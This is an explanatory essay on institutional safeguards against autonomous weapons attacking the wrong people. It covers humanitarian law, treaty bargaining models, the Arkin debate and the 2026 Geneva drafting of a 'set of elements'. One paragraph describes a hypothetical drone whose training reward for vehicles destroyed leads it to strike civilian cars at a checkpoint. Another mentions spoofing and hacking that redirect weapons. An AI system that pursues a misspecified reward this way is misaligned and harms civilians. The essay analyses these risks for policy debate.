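# Institutional safeguards against hostile behaviour by autonomous weapon systems

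## What autonomous weapons are and how they could attack the wrong people

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. For decades, navies have relied on simple versions to shoot down missiles. Newer ones search for targets, and some can work without radio contact. They could attack the wrong people, such as civilians or soldiers who have surrendered. Governments, lawyers and engineers have proposed four kinds of safeguard: treaties, reviews of each weapon before use, human command, and technical limits inside the weapon. Whether these can work is an open question, and people who doubt it often point out that human societies have never managed to prevent war.

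Much of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons happens in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN weapons treaty whose parties decide by consensus. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts text on these weapons. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a "set of elements", draft provisions that a future agreement could use. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries supported the text. But the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, so the CCW's review conference ended in November without one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

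### What counts as autonomous

The GGE's definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) covers any combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, goes through the definition phrase by phrase. Lawyers still argue over how much of a sensor network it covers, but the central test is capability. Just before the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair told delegates that only what the weapon can do matters, not its designer's purpose or its main function.

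The chair also explained that a weapon has to select its own target to fall under the definition. It does this if officers give it a class of objects, such as tanks of a certain type, and it selects which tanks to hit. If officers instead pick out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it, people have chosen the target.

A weapon recognises such a class through a target profile, the sensor pattern that it treats as a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, gives examples in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026): a vehicle's shape, heat or radar signature, speed and direction. Using a target profile doesn't require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons because a footstep or a passing vehicle sets them off.

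The close-in gun that defends a warship is one example. When its radar detects a fast object heading for the ship, software compares the object's speed and course with those of an incoming missile, and the gun fires if they match. A sailor watches and can stop it. The targets are missiles, usually over open water, so there is little else nearby that the software could mistake for one.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area and dives when it has a target. Operators steer many of these through a video link and pick the target themselves. Some models can dive without an operator picking the target, when their sensors match a profile such as that of a military radar. The ICRC counts only these models as autonomous.

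Jamming can make it harder to tell whether a drone is autonomous. When the enemy jams the radio signal a pilot uses to steer an attack drone near the front, an ordinary drone will probably crash or drift away, but one with onboard image recognition can carry on. If the pilot had already marked a particular tank and the drone only keeps tracking it, a person chose the target, and the ICRC does not consider the tracking enough to make the drone autonomous. If the drone starts searching for anything resembling a tank, it is an autonomous weapon, whatever the pilot intended at launch. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that drones used there, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had been programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. Analysts still dispute whether any of them struck a person without human approval.

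Most autonomous weapons in use today are more like a ship's defensive gun than a drone that searches for targets. The ICRC finds that militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. It also sees militaries becoming less strict about these limits and more interested in offensive loitering munitions, swarms and a wider range of targets.

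### Who approves the attack

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes how the US military sorts weapons by the operator's role under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This category includes a guided missile that steers itself to a target someone picked, however sophisticated its electronics. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects targets, and the operator monitors it and can halt an engagement. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon needs no further human action after activation.

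The same loitering munition could operate in all three ways. Its operator might approve each dive, watch a screen with a few seconds to abort, or launch it and leave. The ICRC treats supervised weapons as autonomous too, since the supervisor can step in but does not have to.

Someone who only launches an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. The ICRC concludes that the launcher must judge in advance whether every strike that might follow would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active. It thinks people can do this only under strict limits on targets and surroundings. Such a judgement seems possible for a gun pointed at the sky over the sea, but it is much harder to see how anyone could make it honestly for a drone that will spend an hour over a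 town.

### Two meanings of "no hostility"

A demand that autonomous weapons show no hostility toward humans could mean that they never select a person as a target. It cannot mean that they hurt nobody, because armies buy weapons to harm someone. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed roughly this rule. It would ban lethal autonomous weapon systems that can be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The draft then before the group contained no such ban. Even under one, a weapon could attack a tank and kill its crew.

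The demand could also mean that autonomous weapons may attack only lawful targets. They could then kill enemy soldiers who are still fighting, but not anyone the law protects. From here on, "hostile behaviour" follows this second sense and means force that an autonomous weapon uses against people it should not attack, whether because of an order, a mistake, interference or the system's own learned objectives. Under this definition, a ban on selecting people as targets is one possible way to prevent hostile behaviour.

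The relevant law is international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, a publication of the UN's disarmament research institute, collect its main rules from an earlier ICRC study. That study found that all of them bind the parties in wars between states and in civil wars alike. Four matter most here:

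- Distinction obliges attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at the military side. A gunner may fire at a tank but not at the family car behind it.
- Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive next to the concrete military advantage. A commander may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof.
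- Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm. If a bridge will be just as useful a target in ten minutes, they wait for the school bus to cross.
- Fighters who are out of action have protection too, which covers prisoners, people whom wounds have left defenceless and anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender. A rifleman who drops his weapon and raises his hands is no longer a target.

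Applying these rules requires judgement about context, and the ICRC doubts that a generalised target profile can supply it when the targets are people. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it may look much alike to a sensor. Governments also disagree about what some signals mean. France and Belgium, among others, read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as an offer to talk. A soldier's status can also change within seconds, long after the weapon is launched. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. This legal argument is about what sensors can capture and includes no measure of how often trained soldiers make the same mistakes. The US government, by contrast, argued in a 2018 white paper cited by the Congressional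 Research Service that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians.

### Five routes to the wrong target

An autonomous weapon can work as designed and still attack the wrong people if the order it carries out is unlawful. Suppose a commander besieging a town sets loitering munitions to hit every vehicle that leaves by the eastern road. Families flee by that road, and the munitions destroy their cars as instructed. Some human soldiers would refuse such an order, which a munition cannot do. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the ICRC predicts that some users, including armed groups and criminal organisations, will break the law with these weapons. Less obviously, a commander who releases a large swarm against infantry, knowing that it cannot recognise surrender, may violate the ban on fighting so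 as to leave no survivors, even without explicitly ordering that no one be spared.

An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong people without anyone intending it. In an example from the ICRC, a weapon is set to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, and it hits civilians fleeing in trucks of the same shape. Sensors can tell a submarine from a merchant ship much more easily. Even when the sensors work, a weapon may hit civilians because the use of a vehicle has changed. A bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target, but by the afternoon it may be carrying only civilians again, and its shape will be the same. For this reason the ICRC wants autonomous weapons used only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, whose role rarely changes. It also argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon when they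 could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to set it off has launched an indiscriminate attack.

Enemies will try to cause errors. An opponent might broadcast false satellite-navigation signals, so that a munition sent to patrol an empty valley patrols a village instead. An opponent who broke into the control software could turn a drone against the unit that launched it. The ICRC lists hacking and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the dangers, and notes that such interference is less common in peacetime. It concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war, which makes their safety harder to establish on a test range.

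A weapon can also attack the wrong targets because of how its makers specified or trained it. Suppose developers train a drone in simulation and reward it for each vehicle destroyed. Stationary vehicles are easier to hit, so the drone learns to favour them, and in the field it attacks the queue of cars at a checkpoint. This can happen even if its cameras work flawlessly, because the fault lies in what the training rewarded, and the fault may stay hidden until the surroundings change. The ICRC worries most about systems that keep learning after activation and about swarms whose joint behaviour can be predicted only in terms of probabilities. In its view, a commander could not reasonably anticipate the effects of such weapons, so any use of them would probably be unlawful.

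The last way autonomous weapons can attack the wrong people is by reacting to each other. For example, two rival navies might shadow each other in a crisis with their automatic defences switched on. If a patrol drone from one fleet strays too close, the other fleet's gun may shoot it down. The first fleet's software could then classify the gunfire as an attack and return fire. Sailors would die in a battle that neither government chose, even though both systems worked as their designers intended. The ICRC's reasons for concern include unforeseen interactions with enemy systems and the danger of escalation.

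### What each safeguard is for

The four kinds of safeguard serve different purposes. States included all four in a single draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which the September 2026 text has since replaced.

Treaties can ban some autonomous weapons and limit how states use others. Supporters hope that bans will make unlawful orders rarer, because the weapons won't exist to be misused, and keep weapons with unpredictable learned behaviour out of arsenals. Limiting the types of target that weapons may attack would also reduce misidentification.

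States conduct weapon reviews before adopting a weapon to check that their forces can use it lawfully. These reviews and testing should catch target profiles that confuse civilians with soldiers and objectives that produce the wrong behaviour. They can also expose weaknesses to deception if the testers behave like a resourceful enemy, as the US directive requires.

Under human command, identifiable people authorise the weapon's use, supervise it and are accountable for the result. This is the main defence against an unlawful order once the weapon is in service, because a subordinate can refuse to launch and a court can punish the commander. A supervisor with enough time could also stop a mistaken attack or an exchange of fire between two automatic systems.

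Technical limits are restrictions that engineers build into the weapon, such as a boundary on the map, a time limit, a cap on the number of attacks or a way to switch it off. They contain the damage from misidentification, deception, faulty objectives and escalation, although a false navigation signal can lead the weapon outside its boundary without it detecting the error. They offer little protection against an unlawful order, because the officer who gives the order often also sets the boundary.

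## The argument from war: does failure to prevent war mean failure to restrain weapons?

Some sceptics dismiss all four kinds of safeguard with a single argument about war:

1. Human societies have failed to prevent war.
2. Restraining autonomous weapons takes the same capacities as preventing war.
3. So attempts to restrain autonomous weapons will fail.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, makes a similar argument about treaties. It ridicules the idea that hostile governments will limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals. It also complains that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

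The premise that efforts to prevent war have failed is true only in the sense that they sometimes fail. Wars keep breaking out, but adversaries settle most disagreements without fighting, as the political scientist Erik Gartzke points out in *Blood and robots* (2019). The argument therefore shows at most that restraint on weapons will sometimes fail too. That is almost certainly right, but a safeguard that fails in one case out of ten still protects people in the other nine.

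### Three different tasks

The argument depends mainly on its second premise, which treats three different tasks as one. To prevent a war, rival governments have to settle a dispute they both care about, with nobody above them to enforce the deal. Limiting conduct within a war requires less agreement, because they can disagree about everything else as long as each finds it worthwhile to spare prisoners or leave hospitals alone. To control its own weapons, a government may need no agreement with an enemy. A navy that wants its close-in gun to ignore slow aircraft can set the software that way, test it and discipline officers who change it.

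Success at preventing war doesn't guarantee success at restraining weapons, or the reverse. A software fault in an air-defence battery can cause a country to shoot down an airliner in peacetime, and a country's munitions can stay within their boundary even while it is fighting a brutal war.

Still, the tasks overlap. Suppose an army requires an operator to approve every drone strike, and the enemy jams the radio link. The army may decide that it can keep this rule only if the enemy follows it too, and then controlling its own drones depends partly on a bargain with a rival. An army may also control its weapons very well and use them to kill civilians. So the argument from war is most convincing about treaty limits on weapons that armies badly want, and least convincing about faults that the owner also wants to avoid, such as a drone attacking the unit that launched it.

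### Why governments fight when a deal would cost less

Even for treaties, it matters why efforts to prevent war fail. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the question of why states fight instead of settling. War is costly, so whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand.

In a numerical version of Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and war costs each side 20. Fighting is therefore worth 60 − 20 = 40 to A, which prefers any settlement that gives it more than 40. Fighting is worth 40 − 20 = 20 to B, which prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than 80. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives A between 40 and 80 to war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two sides' costs.

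He gives three reasons why rational governments might still miss it. The first is that they have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and reasons to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

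Governments may also be unable to commit themselves to a deal. A state whose power is growing can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. In 1914, Germany's leaders were more willing to risk war because they feared Russia's growing army.

Finally, the two sides may be fighting over something they can't divide, such as a throne. Fearon found this explanation the least convincing, because governments can usually add money or other issues to a deal. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems.

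Fearon accepts that irrational leaders and domestic politics matter too, but his model shows that two governments could end up at war without anger, cruelty or stupidity. Bluffing and unenforceable promises would also hinder a weapons treaty, so the second premise is somewhat persuasive about treaties. But these problems have little to do with whether a navy can program its own gun.

### What happens when fighting gets cheaper

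Autonomous weapons could change the bargaining. Suppose they cut A's wartime losses from 20 to 5, because A now loses machines instead of soldiers. Fighting is now worth 55 to A, and the bargaining range shrinks to between 55 and 80. Many deals are still possible, so lower losses don't make war inevitable. But if the existing arrangement gives A 50, A no longer prefers it to war, so B has to offer A more to avoid war.

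The risk of war grows when A doesn't know how much B is willing to suffer. In another of Fearon's models, A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand, and B either accepts or fights. Suppose A knows only that B's cost of fighting is between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely. If A's own cost is 20, its best demand is 70, which leads to war 25% of the time. If A's cost is 5, its best demand rises to 77.5 and the chance of war rises to about 44%. The percentages depend on the assumed spread of B's costs, but Fearon proves that in this model the risk of war is above zero whenever A's cost is low enough.

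Lowering the cost of war could also make surprise attacks more tempting. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and A wins a war with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. If war would cost each side 20, some settlements leave both unwilling to attack. If A's cost falls to 5, A will attack unless it gets at least 70, but B will attack if A gets more than 65, so no settlement satisfies both. In general, this happens when the advantage of striking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs. Fearon doubts that this has caused wars by itself, since even the great powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly makes other causes of war worse.

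These examples all assume that autonomy lowers A's cost and changes nothing else. If the same weapons raised B's cost from 20 to 35, the range would run from 55 to 95 and be as wide as before. A's cost might not fall much either. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager 2019) distinguishes the cost of using force from the cost of war. The United States carried out 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 without losing a pilot, but a war with an opponent that can bomb American cities would still be enormously expensive. Remote pilots flew those drones, so the figure is evidence about taking people off the battlefield but only weak evidence about autonomy. Sterbenz and Trager expect autonomous weapons to matter most when a strong state confronts a weak one.

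RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, uses a game model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering economic costs or raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is guaranteed. The dissertation also found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for intervention in a proposed scenario, which is some evidence against the idea that people will back a war more readily if robots fight it.

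Gartzke is more pessimistic. He expects conflict to be more frequent and less decisive when governments risk only machines, because they reveal little about how much they would sacrifice. Such wars could drag on until one side finds a way to inflict losses that matter. With fewer soldiers on the battlefield, civilians become the tempting target. If he is right, these machines could lead to hostile behaviour because people order it, even if their sensors never make a mistake. No war without human combatants has taken place, so his prediction rests on theory and analogy.

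### Why slow detection undermines agreements

Rivals can restrain themselves without trusting each other if each expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. The prisoner's dilemma is a simple model of this. Suppose two states have agreed not to field a certain autonomous weapon. In each round, each state gets 3 points if both keep the agreement and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a state scores higher by cheating, whatever the other does.

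Repetition can change this, because a state that detects cheating can abandon the agreement for good. Whether that threat deters cheating depends on how much governments care about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next round is worth 2.7 now. A government that expects to lose power within months would have a low δ.

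Keeping the agreement forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). If the other side takes k rounds to discover cheating and respond, the cheater gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round, which is worth (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

The table gives the lowest discount factor at which restraint holds. In the last column, the payoff for being the only side to cheat is 9 instead of 5, as it might be with a weapon that gives a large military advantage.

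| Rounds before the other side responds | Lowest δ, cheating pays 5 | Lowest δ, cheating pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A government with a discount factor of 0.8 would keep the original agreement if detection took three rounds and cheat if it took four. If nobody could ever detect cheating, a government would cheat however patient it was.

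The delay, k, includes the time it takes to respond to a violation as well as to detect it. If the United States is as slow to act on violations as the National Institute for Public Policy complains, k is large even when US intelligence services detect them quickly.

*Delayed response strategies repeated games observation lags* derives the more general result that cooperation can survive a limited delay in information, but that the delay acts like a lower discount factor. Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, report an experiment in which people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma earned significantly more when information arrived without delay. Communication also helped. Standard repeated-game models could not explain the effect of delay, so the experiment supports the general point better than it supports the formula.

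The model also assumes there will always be a next round. Fearon compares states facing a large first-strike advantage to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. A dead opponent can't retaliate, so neither gunslinger has reason to hold back for the sake of future cooperation.

Inspections could speed up detection, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that agreements usually break down over them. Inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement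 of that period limited large warships, and spies could check those limits without inspections.

Limits on autonomous weapons look harder to verify than limits on battleships, because the same loitering munition may or may not wait for an operator's approval, depending on its software. A rival might find out which only after an attack.

Coe and Vaynman also note that arming is far more common than war. The rarity of arms control therefore gives a sceptic a stronger argument than war does, because arms control is more directly relevant and has a worse record than the prevention of war. But hostile governments do sometimes agree to limits. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states negotiate for stability and military advantage as well as disarmament, and that the Nixon administration pursued several of these aims at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In a later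 book, Vaynman finds that political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible.

### Could machines behave better than soldiers?

The argument from war assumes that human failings will carry over to autonomous weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has done research for the US Army, thinks some of them need not. In *Ethical robots in warfare* (2009), he contends that engineers can build robots that show no fear, anger, frustration or revenge, and that such robots could *ultimately* (his emphasis) behave more humanely than soldiers.

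IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* lists more of his reasons. A robot can take risks to protect civilians. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a frightened soldier may have only seconds to decide whether to fire, but a robot could wait for a closer look, because waiting would put only a machine at risk. It could also combine information from many sources faster than a person can. In a mixed team, robots could record how everyone behaves and report violations, which might make soldiers more careful.

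Some evidence supports the human half of this comparison. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) describes US Army research in which troops who were stressed, angry, anxious or grieving were more likely to say that they had mistreated civilians. These are soldiers' own reports, and they don't prove that the emotions caused the mistreatment. They also can't be used to estimate how often a robot would attack the wrong people.

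Emotions can protect people too. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, human attacks stall or break down under physical and psychological stress, while autonomous units would keep advancing until their programming stopped them. A robot that felt no anger would also feel no pity if a commander ordered a massacre. *Crimes of Dispassion* adds that making killing official and routine weakens moral restraint, and that autonomous weapons amplify this effect.

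In *Robots at war*, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey (2019) thinks Arkin's robots are far out of reach. He calls the machines that would make these decisions "not bright enough to be called stupid". He also warns that an enemy could trick them into wrongful killing, and that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to hold anyone responsible for fatal accidents. Sharkey (2012) also criticised describing military robots in human terms, because it obscures the legal questions. Better software could make the machines more intelligent, but it would do less to establish who is responsible for accidents, and an enemy would keep looking for new ways to trick them.

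The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, objects on different grounds, arguing that international humanitarian law implicitly requires human judgement whenever someone applies distinction, proportionality or military necessity. If so, even a robot with an excellent record would be unacceptable, because nobody would have made the judgement that the law requires. Asaro would rather spend the research money on helping people make better decisions. Arkin's robot would then have to outperform a soldier who has the same sensors and a computer that warns of civilians nearby. Some of Arkin's benefits don't require an armed robot, since a machine can record violations with a camera.

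Other critics appeal to dignity. Human Rights Watch objects that a machine would kill without being able to understand the value of a human life. But Amanda Sharkey (2018) advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons compromise dignity too.

In his reply, *Counterpoint*, Arkin says that the present level of civilian casualties is "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and that autonomous weapons should have only limited uses, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. The robot would need only "bounded morality", meaning that it keeps to moral standards in the situations its designers planned for. Limiting the uses is a reasonable answer to doubts about the machines' abilities, but it reduces the benefit, because a robot guarding an empty strip of land can't save many civilians. It also doesn't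 answer Asaro, who objects to handing the judgement to a machine however well it performs.

Arkin also acknowledges, in *Military robotics and the robotics community's responsibility*, that robots might make countries more willing to go to war. That could cancel the benefit even if he is right about how the robots would behave. If autonomous weapons cut civilian deaths per operation by 30% but governments launched 50% more operations, total civilian deaths would rise by 5%.

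Theory can't establish those percentages, how much autonomy lowers the cost of war against a particular opponent, or how long a government could hide a violation. Whether machines attack the wrong people less often than soldiers also has to be measured. A fair test would put both in the same situations, among civilians and people trying to surrender, against an opponent doing everything possible to fool them.

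## Treaty proposals: what the Geneva texts would require

The argument from war threatens treaties more than any other safeguard, because rivals have to agree on them. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. They set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), and in 2023 they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words let governments work on the same document whether or not they want a treaty.

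The set of elements adopted on 4 September 2026 is not binding. States could later turn its provisions into a treaty or a political declaration, or do nothing with them. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, along with drafts from December 2025, June and July 2026, and the day before adoption. The provisions changed a good deal between those drafts, and most of the changes weakened them.

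### What the provisions ask of an army

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to the CCW's parties at a preparatory meeting a week later. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, the result contains a characterisation of the weapons, prohibitions and regulations under IHL, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle, and measures on accountability. The GGE on LAWS had set out detailed wording for each of these in December 2025.

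The December draft prohibited systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law. It also prohibited using any system in an attack if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. An army might therefore lawfully release a munition over a desert where only tanks are moving, but break the rule by releasing the same one over a town.

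For every other system, the draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The army would have to put the munitions under a responsible chain of command. It would also have to limit the types of target (for instance, to tanks), the time (twenty minutes), the area (a box five kilometres wide) and the number of attacks (two dives). The munitions could not significantly change these mission parameters without a person, including by learning in flight. The army would also need a way to deactivate them in time, or a mechanism to make them destroy or disable themselves. Turkey's statement on the last evening shows that the limit on changing mission parameters was still in the text. Turkey put on record that it understood the paragraph to permit autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had authorised.

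Before deployment, the army would conduct a legal review and test the munitions in realistic conditions. It would train the people who use them and take steps against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having reason to doubt it. If engineers later changed the software that selects targets, the army would review the weapon again. The wording on states' legal reviews became firmer during the drafting, from "should" in December to "must" by the last evening, though Turkey insisted that this only restated whatever duty each state already had.

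The accountability provisions start from the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The December wording required states to hold individuals accountable and maintain "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate possible violations, so the state that launched a weapon would investigate its own strike.

Diplomats call this combination the two-tier approach, which prohibits some systems and regulates the rest. The prohibitions add less than they seem to, because they cover weapons and attacks that IHL already forbids. For example, a commander may not use an indiscriminate weapon, whether or not it is autonomous. Most of what was new in the December draft was in the regulations, such as the limits on time and area, so what happened to them during the last months of drafting matters a great deal.

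### What the drafters took out

| Provision | Present in | Gone by |
|---|---|---|
| Use only against military objects | December 2025 draft | July 2026 |
| No manufacture, stockpiling or transfer of systems that cannot comply with IHL | December and July drafts | 3 September |
| Predictable and reliable operation | July draft | 4 September |
| Explainability and traceability | July draft | 4 September |
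| Regard for ethical considerations | December draft | 4 September |
| Rules apply to design and development | December draft | 4 September |

The chair cut the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have, so he left the subject to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut, and Armenia regretted the lack of any provision on the risk that these weapons end up with someone other than the buyer. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package.

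Further deletions followed within a day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, after officials had switched off the cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. The American and Russian diplomats removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", the provision on ethics, and a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch also lists explainability, traceability, design and development among the deletions. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions. Austria publicly gave a similar account the following week, complaining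 of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

Dropping the predictability provision leaves a gap. The ICRC had valued it because it turned a general ban on indiscriminate attacks into a specific property that a weapon has or lacks. Commanders are still barred from launching a weapon whose effects they can't anticipate, but the text no longer requires weapons to be built with predictable effects, and commanders usually have no way to inspect the software.

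### Why the definition was worth fighting over

These provisions apply only to weapons that meet the characterisation in paragraph 25. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, a few governments, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted in 2025 on keeping the word "lethal". The adopted formula therefore refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Critics of the word worried about a weapon that usually destroys radars but could kill people. Under the chair's reading, a system with the lethal capability counts even when its owner uses it for something else, which largely addresses this concern.

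Some delegations had wanted a test based on a weapon's purpose or primary function instead of its capability. Suppose a company sells a remotely piloted drone whose software can search for tanks if the radio link fails. Under a capability test, the drone is an autonomous weapon even while a pilot is steering it. If governments had chosen primary function, the manufacturer could have escaped the rules on autonomous weapons by describing the drone as piloted and the search mode as a backup.

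A broad definition also has drawbacks. In his article for EJIL: Talk!, Sari compares the adopted wording, which refers to components "operating together", with earlier drafts, which required them to be "functionally integrated". A missile battery may receive data from a military weather station but can fire without it, so the older wording left the station out. In a modern network, one sensor might find a target, a second confirm it and a third system fire, and the roles may change from one attack to the next. Sari warns that states might have to conduct weapon reviews of equipment that isn't a weapon, merely because it could contribute to such an attack. The chair believes the new wording means the same as the old.

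The exception for a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that officers have picked out, narrows the definition again. If a scout films twelve tanks in a wood and an officer sends four munitions that divide the tanks among themselves, the exception applies, even though software determines which crews die. Other orders are harder to classify. "Every vehicle now on the eastern road" could describe a formation that the officer has identified or a class of targets that the munition has to search for, and an army that wants to avoid the rules will call it a formation.

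The two tests also don't match, because capability is a property of the weapon, while officers pick out a formation when they use it. The chair told delegates to read the sentences together. The most consistent reading would keep a munition that can choose from a class under the rules even when officers give it a formation. But the chair gave these explanations orally, before the adoption. Turkey then noted that the paragraph is only descriptive and leaves room for future understandings, so negotiators could reopen these questions.

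### The two rules the ICRC wants to add

In August the ICRC called the July draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, but also asked for two rules that go beyond existing law. One is its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks.

The ICRC gives two reasons for the ban on targeting people besides the difficulty of recognising surrender. First, police or border guards could use the same weapons outside war, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary, and a machine that fires when someone crosses a line can't try anything else first. Second, the ICRC says experience with other weapons suggests that armed groups and criminals would acquire anti-personnel models and modify them.

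Earlier drafts included the restriction to military objectives by nature, in slightly different words, and the ICRC argues that removing it seriously undermined the text. With both rules in place, a navy could keep its close-in gun and an army could use munitions that attack tanks or radars. The army could not use a sentry gun that fires at people, including the kind Arkin proposes for a demilitarised zone, or a munition that attacks any truck with a certain shape.

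Under these rules, autonomous weapons could not attack much of an enemy army, which consists largely of infantry and of supplies in ordinary trucks. This is a real military disadvantage, especially where jamming makes piloted drones unreliable. But infantry and trucks are also the targets that sensors most easily confuse with civilians, so the military disadvantage is greatest in the situations where the rules protect civilians most. A government's view of the rules will depend on how it weighs that disadvantage against the protection of civilians.

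### What the governments argue

Russia maintains that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and at the September meeting it saw no convincing argument for preventive bans. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that human control is important but each state should decide its form. Russia may be right about reducing harm, in which case a broad ban would lead to more deaths. Letting each state decide the form of control is harder to defend, because a government could launch a swarm over a town with nobody monitoring it and still call this its chosen form of control. Austria worries that such a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law.

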